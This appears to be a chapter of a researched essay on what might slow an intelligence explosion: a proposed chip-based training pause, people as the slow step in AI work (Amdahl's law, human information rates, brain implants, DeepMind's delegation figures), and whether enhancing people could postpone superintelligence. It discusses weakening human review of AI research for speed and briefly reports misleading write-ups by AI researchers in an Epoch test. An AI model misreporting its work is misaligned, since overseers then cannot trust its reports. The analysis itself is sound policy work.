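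A rule that binds everyone would remove that penalty. By July, 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for such a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter did not ask for a slowdown yet.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Its plan includes a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compares this to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest, but agrees that existing AI could support years of economic growth while development stopped.

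Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that excludes China, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He also finds that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident about safety, or how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

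Waiting does harm even if everyone takes part, for example by delaying cures for diseases. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan favour preparing for a slowdown without starting one. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose that governments first define the level of automated AI research that would be dangerous. Companies that crossed it would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, particularly if governments write the rules badly. Their approach avoids an unnecessary delay, but it relies on governments noticing the threshold in time, and they might have only weeks to act if AI improves itself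 quickly.

Another proposal would restrict computing power directly. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years, and two of them explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are practically useless for training. Because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, governments would have relatively few factories to watch, but they would also have to account for the training chips that already exist.

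How well this worked would depend on σ, whose value Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. Suppose the pause cut the computing power for experiments to a tenth, while the inference-only chips ran enough AI researchers to raise research labour a hundredfold. In the formula above, research effort would fall to about a fifth of its old level if σ were 0.5, but rise to about 27 times that level if σ were 2. In the second case, developers could apply ten years of improvements in algorithms as soon as the pause ended. The designers say the chips could be set up to run only approved models. If σ is high, the approval would also have to cover what the models work on.

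## People as the slow step

Even with plenty of chips and no imposed delays, an AI that works for people has to wait for them. They have to tell it what they want, pass on things nobody has written down (such as which customer won't accept a late delivery), and check its work. Even if the AI does everything in between a hundred times faster than a person could, these steps still take people as long as before.

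### What a slow tenth costs

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job gains when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was,

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days. AI now does 90 days of the work 100 times faster, in 0.9 days, and people still need 10 days for the rest. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it runs about 9.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times.

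| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The top row has the same numbers as the earlier example of research with too little computing power at a σ of 0.5, because the two formulas are identical when the weights are equal.

In the 10.9-day version, people account for 92% of the time. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a day. Halving the time people take would save five days and raise the speedup to about 17 times. Once AI is fast, nearly all the remaining gains come from reducing that time.

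The human part of the work can often change, although Amdahl's law treats it as fixed. People can hand over bigger jobs, so that ten days of instructing and checking cover work that would once have taken years, instead of 90 days. One person can also supervise several projects at once, so that a company finishes many more projects although none of them gets faster. That helps the company more than it speeds up an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI has to wait for the one before.

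### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure how fast people can take in and give out information. Their unit is the bit, the information you get from one fair coin toss. They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, and convert that number into bits.

An expert typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same.

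Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason people process information slowly. A speaker talking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, who study the cube before they start turning it. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second, almost without moving. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect something like a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than shows up in behaviour.

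The figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. It lists speech at 39, three times the rate for listening to a talk. Part of the difference comes from what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one estimate of 39 bits a second based on sounds and another of 13 based on words. A factor of three or four hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain a factor of a hundred million. It matters more to someone instructing an AI, but even the highest rates are tiny by a computer's standards.

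According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and the body updates them 10 times a second.

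Whether those bits should count depends on the question. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The fingers and eyes have to coordinate precisely, but they carry out a single decision, and a skilled solver makes only a few such decisions a second. Telling an AI what to build means making decisions, so the low figure applies.

The objection matters more for unwritten knowledge. A pianist can't explain in words how hard to press each key, but a recording of the pianist's hands contains that information. People could pass some physical skills to machines much faster than 10 bits a second by letting the machines watch. Watching helps less with a skill like choosing a good experiment, because most of the work leaves no visible trace.

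### How people compare with computers

The best-known comparison of human and machine communication rates comes from Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) puts the fastest human rate, by talking or reading, at 60 bits a second, and a modern computer's at gigabits a second. One gigabit a second is about 17 million times the human rate.

Later versions use speech alone. Lawrence's lecture notes, *R255*, use an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that an English word carries 12 bits on average. At 160 words a minute, speech carries about 2,000 bits a minute. Slides by Lawrence (2026) compare this with 600 billion bits a minute, which is 300 million times as much.

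Lawrence is most interested in how much of its computation a mind can share. He divides computing power by communication rate and calls the result the embodiment factor. It is about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10¹⁶ for a person, if simulating a brain takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is a guess. He compares people to Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could move only one eyelid after a stroke and dictated a book by blinking, at two minutes a word. Bauby thought as fast as anyone else but could communicate very little of what he thought, and Lawrence sees everyone as having a milder form of the same limitation.

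The ratio of 300 million exaggerates the gap because the human figure counts only choices that make a difference, while the machine figure counts all raw data, most of which could be predictable or useless. A fairer comparison would apply the typist's measure to both. A language model that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits a second, 25 times as many as the typist. Even so, the model writes roughly ten times faster than most people read, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

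Instructing an agent and understanding its results also have different limits. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents work together, estimates that people can instruct an agent at no more than about 20 bits a second, the rate of speech, and notes that dictation software is already close to that limit. There is more room to improve how agents present results, because people take in a diagram or a dashboard faster than prose, but this doesn't help someone who hasn't managed to explain what they want.

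### The channel is rarely full

An expert typist working for eight hours could send an AI about 57,600 words, the length of a short novel. Hardly anyone gives that many words of instruction in a day. People spend most of their time with AI working out what to ask for, reading the results and deciding what they mean. They therefore seldom reach the limit of 10 bits a second, and raising it might not save much time.

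The more a listener already knows, the fewer words an instruction needs. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene in which a man comes home, finds his partner sitting silently, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realizes he knows about her mother. He could tell her this without words only because they share years of history. A new assistant, human or artificial, would need most of that history explained.

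An AI that remembered its user's past projects and preferences could work from much shorter instructions. Zheng and Meister suggest something similar for paralyzed people who use robots. If the robot can predict what its user is likely to want, "sip beer" is a complete command. This is a practical reason to want continual learning, since users wouldn't have to spend time repeating themselves.

### Reading the brain directly

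Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link to the brain because communicating with a computer through your fingers is "just too slow". Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

Their article cites two implants that set benchmarks. Both turn the brain activity of people who can't move or speak normally into text.

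| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a talk | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |

The speech implant was about half as fast as a good typist, before accounting for mistakes. Brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery have been much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested one as a pointing device, and people managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with it, compared with about 5 to 6 with an ordinary mouse.

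These devices can still help patients a great deal. Nautilus describes a man known as Pancho, who lost his speech after a stroke and for years had to spell out words with a pointer. In 2019 surgeons placed a sheet of electrodes on his brain, and with training he could make words appear on a screen by trying to say them. Pancho gained a lot because his other ways of communicating were so slow. A healthy person would have to accept the risks of brain surgery for something slower than typing or speaking.

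Implants will probably improve, but Jiang argues that adding electrodes speeds up only part of the process. More electrodes record more signals, and software can extract more information from them, but the user still has to decide which information to express. A word can be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, are reading it, or have just decided not to say it. A computer that acted on all three would make many mistakes. Software can predict the user's choices so that they have to confirm fewer of them, so Jiang expects real gains at first, then diminishing ones.

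Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who thinks that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the speed limit on conscious thought. Jiang is more cautious, because all the measurements so far come from people using their ordinary bodies, and the brain might form plans faster than anyone has measured.

Even a perfect interface would speed up the 100-day project only a little. If people spend two of their ten days typing and speaking, and the other eight reading and deciding, eliminating the typing and speaking would shorten the project from 10.9 days to 8.9. That would raise the speedup from about 9 times to about 11.

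### How much people still do at Google

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, with figures on how much of the company's own work AI had taken over. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but in September staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The other 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute directly, as Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* explains. People also checked every change before release, including those an agent had made alone.

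The 88% is a share of changes, so it doesn't show how much time people spent on them. The person might have typed one sentence of guidance or rewritten half the program. If the fully delegated changes took no human time and the others took as long as they did without AI, the work would go only about 14% faster. In practice AI speeds up the others too, but nobody outside DeepMind can tell by how much.

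It is also hard to say how long this will last, because the only two data points fit both linear and exponential growth. If the delegated share keeps gaining 4.4 percentage points every five months, it will take more than seven years to reach 90%. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, 59% every five months, it will get there in under two years.

DeepMind found no statistically significant speedup of its AI research as a whole, although its internal index of progress had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091. Amdahl's law would lead you to expect this if people were the slow step, but you would also expect it if experiments were short of computing power. The published figures don't separate the two explanations. To do that, DeepMind would have to report how long its agents wait for people and how long they wait for chips.

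The evidence is better on which tasks still need people. People at DeepMind were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. Cunningham and colleagues similarly give "lack of taste" as a reason why human labour might remain a bottleneck in AI research. If it does, each added AI agent would help less, because the agents would produce more results than the people with taste could use.

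Google's leaders made more confident claims than those in the safety report. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting this process with the company's recent leap in capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the delegation figures stop in September.

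### Checking the work

The same problem exists outside software, in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck. Agents can propose hypotheses and design experiments, but someone then has to find out which ideas are good. Peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers, may struggle to keep up.

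If people have to check an AI's work, the checking limits how much time they save, however fast the AI is. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do it, and a fraction *q* of the AI's attempts pass. Each accepted piece then takes *c*/*q* as much human time as doing it by hand. If checking takes a fifth of the time and half the attempts pass, each accepted piece takes 40% as much human time, so people can get through at most 2.5 times as much work. If 90% pass, the limit rises to 4.5 times. If only 20% pass, people save no time.

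More reliable AI therefore eases the human bottleneck even if people still check everything. Misleading write-ups, like those in Epoch's test of AI researchers, worsen the bottleneck because reviewers have to check them much more carefully, which raises *c*.

Some work is too big for one person to check line by line. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI ported Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 42 working weeks to read it all. Forty-two reviewers could do it in one week, and a good set of automated tests could make most of the reading unnecessary.

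Mathematicians have gone furthest in handing over the checking to computers. Genewein and colleagues also cite hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A mathematician then only has to check that the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, is the one people cared about. Few other fields have anything like this, and no program can certify that a business plan is sound or that a new model is safe.

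### When people leave the loop

All of this slows AI down only while people remain part of the work. Genewein and colleagues point out that tasks that still need people become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. If a company's AI works a thousand times faster than its reviewers, an hour of review becomes the most expensive part of the job, mostly because of the work it delays.

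Removing the last human step could speed up work suddenly. Suppose AI does 99% of a project 10,000 times faster than people could, and people still do the rest. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes about 99 times faster. If AI takes over the remaining 1% at the same speed, the project goes 10,000 times faster. Someone who saw only the finished projects would have seen steady, moderate progress until then, because the human part hid how fast the AI was.

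A real jump would be smaller, because AI research would still have to wait for training runs and experiments. But the example is a reason not to take today's modest speedups as a sign that the limit is far from being lifted. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in 2026 that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, or sooner if governments didn't intervene. They know the systems better than anyone, but that doesn't make them good at predicting dates. DeepMind's delegation figures suggest that there was still a long way to go that autumn.

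A laboratory could also shorten the wait without full automation. It could let its AI make small decisions alone and refer only the large ones to people, or have one AI check another and ask people to review a random sample. Both options give up some human control for speed. If people check only 5% of the changes, they need a twentieth of the time, but they will probably miss a serious mistake that occurs only once.

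### People who stay by choice or by law

Even when AI can do a job as well and as cheaply as a person, people may keep doing it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability" from automation, because slow adoption or regulation could keep human researchers in place after they are no longer technically needed. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of self-improvement because of concerns about losing control. In September 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

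People have other roles because AI is supposed to serve them. Jiang notes that law and ordinary life depend on consent, intention and responsibility, which is why a brain implant shouldn't send a message that its user hasn't approved. The same reasoning applies to AI in general. An AI could plan an operation in a second, but the patient would still need time to decide whether to have it. Even if the AI correctly predicted the patient's answer, most people would still want to be asked.

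These roles can delay an intelligence explosion only if they are part of the process that improves AI. A rule that people must understand and approve each new generation of AI before it helps build the next would cause a delay, because each generation would take at least as long as its approval. Patients who take a week to decide about surgery don't slow down the training of the next model.

Such a rule is easy to follow in name only. A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, which is enough to click a button but not to find a subtle fault. Competition encourages this kind of cursory review. A law could require the same review from everyone, but it would have to specify what reviewers must check and give them enough time to check it.

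## Whether enhancing people would postpone the singularity

Human augmentation means raising people's mental ability with implants, genetic selection, drugs or other technology. More intelligent people would be less of a bottleneck and harder for machines to overtake, and some supporters of augmentation think it could postpone the singularity. Whether they are right depends partly on how they define the singularity.

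### Staying a step ahead

In *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”* (2014), Philip Kennedy of the company Neural Signals argued that brain implants could keep people "one step ahead of intelligent computers", and so delay or even prevent the singularity. He imagined electrodes all over the surface of the brain and in some deeper structures, where surgeons already place them to treat Parkinson's disease. The electrodes would record from the brain and stimulate it, giving a person total memory, access to all information, unlimited powers of calculation, and instant communication with anyone.

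Kennedy thought such a person would be more intelligent than any computer of the time. But computers will have improved by the time the implants exist, and Kennedy left open whether enhanced people would also beat the computers of 2029 or 2045.

Kennedy acknowledged other problems, including that the brain might not cope with so much information. In experiments he cites, researchers sent artificial sensations directly into monkeys' brains. The monkeys couldn't interpret them at first, but in time they developed what amounted to a new sense, and then learned new tasks faster. Learning one new sense is far less than absorbing all human knowledge, and Kennedy doubted that a brain could store that much. He thought the knowledge would more likely stay in attached computers or in the cloud, and that people might search it much as they now use Google. If they did, the implant would offer them little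 more than a phone does.

Another problem is that bodies age. Kennedy proposed moving the brain into a robotic shell with a miniature heart, lungs and nutrient supply, an idea he had already used in *2051*, a short novel written under a pseudonym. But people without bodies wouldn't have children, so machines would still overtake us once the last human brain died. He considered growing babies in factories from stored eggs and sperm, which he found repellent, and regrowing whole human bodies. He also expected governments to want enhanced people as soldiers and police, who could dominate everyone else. He thought the technology should therefore be available to all, but didn't explain how to achieve this.

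Kennedy uses "singularity" to mean the moment when machines surpass people, and his argument depends on that meaning. He takes it from Kurzweil, but the singularity Kurzweil predicts requires people to connect their brains to AI, so Kennedy's implants would help bring it about.

### A moving target

Genewein and colleagues had the same problem when they defined superintelligence by comparison with people. Better tools, education and textbooks make people more capable, so human performance is a "moving target". In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

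They avoid this by fixing the human side of the comparison. Their superintelligence has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years using 2010 technology. It also has to be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. Nothing invented since 2010 can raise this bar, so Kennedy's implants couldn't postpone superintelligence in this sense unless they also slowed AI.

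Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it does practically as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Augmentation could matter a lot under this definition, because an AI wouldn't meet it if an enhanced mathematician could still catch errors the AI missed. Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside partly because it might put the bar much higher, if people can use AI to amplify their abilities far into the superhuman range. They also thought it could mislead people, because even if humans could no longer add any useful thinking, someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

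The effect of enhancement also depends on which people AI is compared with. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the cleverest person alive, so one successful implant could make that standard harder to meet. Genewein and colleagues compare human-level AI with the median person of today, so their standard would stay the same however many people had implants.

### Moving the mark without slowing AI

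As an invented example, suppose human ability is 100 on some scale and AI ability is 50, growing by 50% a year. The table compares people whose ability stays at 100 with people whose ability rises by 10% a year.

| Year | AI | People without augmentation | People gaining 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 113 | 100 | 121 |
| 3 | 169 | 100 | 133 |

The time AI takes to catch up is

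log(100 ÷ 50) ÷ log(AI's yearly growth factor ÷ people's yearly growth factor)

Without augmentation, the yearly growth factors are 1.5 for AI and 1 for people, and AI passes people after about 1.7 years. If augmentation raises people's factor to 1.1, AI passes them after about 2.2 years, roughly six months later. AI still reaches 113 in year 2 in both cases, so it can do the same things then whether or not people are still ahead.

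People who improved by 30% a year would stay ahead for 4.8 years, and if they improved by 50% a year, AI would never catch up. A one-time improvement would delay AI much less. If an implant doubled everyone's ability once, at the start, AI would need an extra 1.7 years to catch up, or less than four extra months if it were growing tenfold a year.

Enhancing people could prolong human control of AI even if AI developed just as fast, because someone at 121 has a better chance than someone at 100 of understanding and correcting the work of an AI at 113. This kind of delay would therefore help with dangers that depend on the gap between AI and the people in charge of it, but not with those that depend only on what AI can do.

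The example assumes that a single number can measure intelligence and that "10% more intelligent" means something. IQ, the usual measure, only ranks people against each other, so nobody can convert a gain of 10 IQ points into a percentage. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, IQ scores rose without any implants by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending.

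### Why implants might not keep up

Bostrom discussed brain implants in chapter 2 of the book and thought they were unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4* lists his reasons: the surgery is risky, our existing ways of getting information in and out are hard to beat, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The eye alone can send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. Sending in more data wouldn't help people think faster without an upgrade to the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. Bostrom pointed out that a device able to do all that interpretation would itself be a human-level AI, and it would work just as well outside the skull.

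Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, estimated that the available kinds of augmentation would not let people keep up with human-level AI for more than "a few weeks or months". AI research would keep improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, so a combination of the two would soon be effectively an AI system. He thought the bottleneck was how fast people think, which a better connection between brain and AI doesn't change.

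To see what he means, imagine a person whose brain contributes 100 units of ability and whose implant contributes as much as the best AI. When AI's ability is 100, the brain supplies half of the person's total. When AI's ability reaches 10,000, the brain supplies about 1%. By this measure, the person is always ahead of AI, with 10,100 units to its 10,000 in the second case. Kennedy could call that staying a step ahead, but it is close to the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues wanted to exclude, in which people match a superintelligence by using one.

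Shulman gave his estimate in an online comment, without a calculation to support it. The estimate depends on AI improving very quickly once it reaches human level. If the returns to AI research turned out to be poor, enhanced people could stay competitive for much longer.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reach a similar conclusion in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T car. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would build one before racing cars existed, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car. They argue that biology is much harder to improve than a machine that engineers can redesign from scratch.

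The analogy is incomplete because a person can use an AI, whereas a horse can't drive a car. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that if an implant let someone download experiences and control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. Faster computers would widen the gap because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they help AI more than they help people.

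Whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer, is the option that avoids most of these objections. Emulated people could run faster and make copies of themselves, as an AI can. Shulman thought emulation probably had far more potential than implants, but he expected it to come after advanced AI, which could develop it quickly. It would also be debatable whether emulations still counted as people, and so whether machines had overtaken us.

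### Enhanced people could build AI sooner

Vinge saw augmentation, which he called Intelligence Amplification, as a way to reach the singularity. In 1993 he thought it was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing, because any better way of finding and sharing information makes people a little more intelligent. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He expected augmentation to be easier than AI because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so improving them should take less work than fully understanding them and building a machine to match.

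Some of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Others were closer to Kennedy's. He thought a direct link to the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million. But adding a fast new channel to the ones people already have would be far harder, unless the electrodes were in place while the brain was forming. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he expected no gain in intelligence for the first few years.

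Vinge defines the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any means. If Kennedy's implants worked as well as he hoped, they would postpone the moment when machines surpass people, but they would also cause a singularity in Vinge's sense.

Augmentation might even set off its own intelligence explosion. A reader of *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine": an ultraintelligent person could improve people better than anyone else can, and the improved people could do it better still. The argument is about as sound as Good's, but the loop would be extremely slow. If each generation has to grow up before it can improve the next, each would take over twenty years, compared with months for AI. Another reader pointed out that even someone far more intelligent than John von Neumann would not have time to master every field. Such a person also couldn't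 merge memories with thousands of copies.

The more immediate effect would be on AI research, because enhanced people could work on it too. If a lack of human judgment is holding back AI research, cleverer researchers would speed it up.

In the example, suppose that augmentation raises human ability by 10% a year and also raises AI's growth from 50% to 65% a year. AI still passes people after 1.7 years, the same as without augmentation, because it still gains on them by 50% a year (1.65 ÷ 1.1 = 1.5). But it reaches 100, the original human level, about four months earlier. If augmentation helped AI research any more than this, AI would also overtake people sooner.

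Nobody knows how large this effect would be. If AI research is limited more by computing power than by ideas, better researchers may add little. But the research behind augmentation could also advance AI directly. To load knowledge into a brain, scientists would first have to work out how the brain represents it. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that AI researchers might use a partial answer before biologists finish the work. Shulman makes the same point about brain emulation, where understanding a few of the brain's algorithms might be enough to build an AI that uses them.

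Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be a clearly safer route to the singularity, but he couldn't conclude that it was. He worried that enhanced individuals would form a "sinister elite". People evolved to compete, sometimes murderously, and he thought an AI built from scratch might be kinder.

### Halting AI first

Soares and Yudkowsky nevertheless favour making people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that governments should first shut down frontier AI development, and that enhanced people could then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They say augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even people well past Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment in the rush of an AI race.

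Soares and Yudkowsky argue that researchers who think they have solved alignment might be making the same kind of mistake as alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that feeling from knowledge. With a superintelligence, researchers may not get a second attempt. But Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Soares and Yudkowsky hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalizations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

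There isn't much evidence that higher intelligence stops people from getting attached to bad theories. Very clever scientists do get attached to them, and it is speculative to say that somewhat cleverer ones would not. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves say it is very uncertain whether enhancing people would work. But they think it deserves far more investment, because enhanced people would have roughly the same emotions and motives as everyone else, which nobody can promise of an AI. They also take seriously the risk that a small group of enhanced people might seize power. They would reduce that risk by choosing people who are already visibly altruistic and raising their intelligence slowly.

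In this plan the halt causes nearly all the delay. Suppose AI stops at 75 in the example for 25 years, during which human ability rises from 100 to 120 and then stays there. If AI then resumes growing at 50% a year, it passes people about 25 years and five months later than it otherwise would have, with 25 years due to the halt and five months to augmentation. Augmentation might make the time useful, though, if the enhanced researchers find a solution that ordinary ones would have missed.

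Implants could also contribute to a halt if, as Shulman suggested, they let American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty. This would require implants that detect lies reliably and leaders who agree to have them. If it worked, it would slow AI itself, unlike making people cleverer.

### How long it takes to enhance people

Kenta Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, modelled a race between people and an AI whose ability grows exponentially. It has three stages:

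1. AI is below the human level, and nobody needs augmentation.
2. AI is above the human level, but people with implants can keep up.
3. Implants reach their limit, and people have to add brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

The limit on implants comes from Kitamura's assumption about consent, that a decision is yours only if your own brain does the processing that settles it. The machine attached to the brain can grow without limit, but the brain can handle only so much information passing between them. Extra brain tissue lets the brain handle more, but it threatens your identity more as it grows, so Kitamura prefers to combine it with implants, which requires less tissue.

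If implants could double human ability and AI grew by 50% a year, the second stage would last 1.7 years. Ten years after matching people, AI would be at about 58 times the human level. If ability were proportional to the amount of brain tissue, a person who kept up only by adding tissue would need another 57 brains' worth, or about 80 kilograms. Kitamura calls this approach theoretically unlimited, but acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast anyone could develop the technology. That omission matters a great deal because, in the model, each kind of augmentation is in effect available as soon as people need it.

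Today's implants restore abilities that healthy people already have, such as typing or moving a cursor, so they are far from the second stage.

Drugs and better nutrition would work sooner, but *SRG 4* describes the gains from current methods as modest. One reader of the guide put the average benefit of correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 IQ points. That is well worth having where people lack iodine, but it wouldn't help researchers who already get enough.

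Embryo selection is further along, since parents can already buy it. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), a company scores their DNA, and the parents choose which one to implant. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could find a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one is half of that, about 7 points. With five embryos the expected gain is about 5 points, roughly double what a 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated.

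The 7 points are easy to check. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the differences in ability between siblings. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and if half of the variation in IQ is within families, the standard deviation among siblings is about 10.6 points. The expected gain is therefore

1.54 × √0.19 × 10.6 ≈ 7.1 points

The formula also shows that the benefit of extra embryos falls off quickly. With a hundred, the first number rises only to 2.51 and the gain to 11.6 points. Few couples could produce a hundred embryos today, but City News Service's *Super babies?* describes a startup that is trying to turn ordinary blood cells into human eggs.

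The 19% figure may not be right. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that such scores can pick up social differences, because people with similar genes tend to live in similar places and circumstances. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which should remove much of this problem, but they were all of European ancestry and the measure was a single reasoning test. A week before the launch, an American advertising watchdog found that the company hadn't shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The average gain could still be 7 points, because a score that explains 19% of the differences will often pick the wrong embryo. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls the technology unproven, and its ethics committee (2026) says that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits.

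Even if Nucleus is right, embryo selection would be too slow to keep up with AI. A child from an embryo chosen in September 2026 would be born in mid-2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is relatively late, 2040, but the child would still be only about 13 then. There are also very few screened children. City News Service reported that there were hundreds worldwide in 2025, the oldest just over five, and that a full cycle cost $50,000 to $200,000.

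Over a longer period the effect could be considerable. If every child gained 7 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. Some of them would presumably go into AI research. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) predicted that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

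Soares and Yudkowsky's plan requires people smarter than Einstein, and a gain of 7 IQ points won't produce them. Bostrom discussed a stronger method, iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into one human generation. He thought genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Gene editing might also achieve more than selection, but Axios (2025) reported that scientists were still developing and debating its use on embryos. With either method, the children would still need time to grow up.

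A halt would have to last until the enhanced people had grown up and had time to work on alignment. If a powerful genetic method were ready in ten years, the first people to benefit would turn 25 about 36 years from now, and Soares and Yudkowsky would then want to give them years or decades for that work. The ten-year pause on training frontier models that researchers proposed in October 2026 would end before the first of these children was born.

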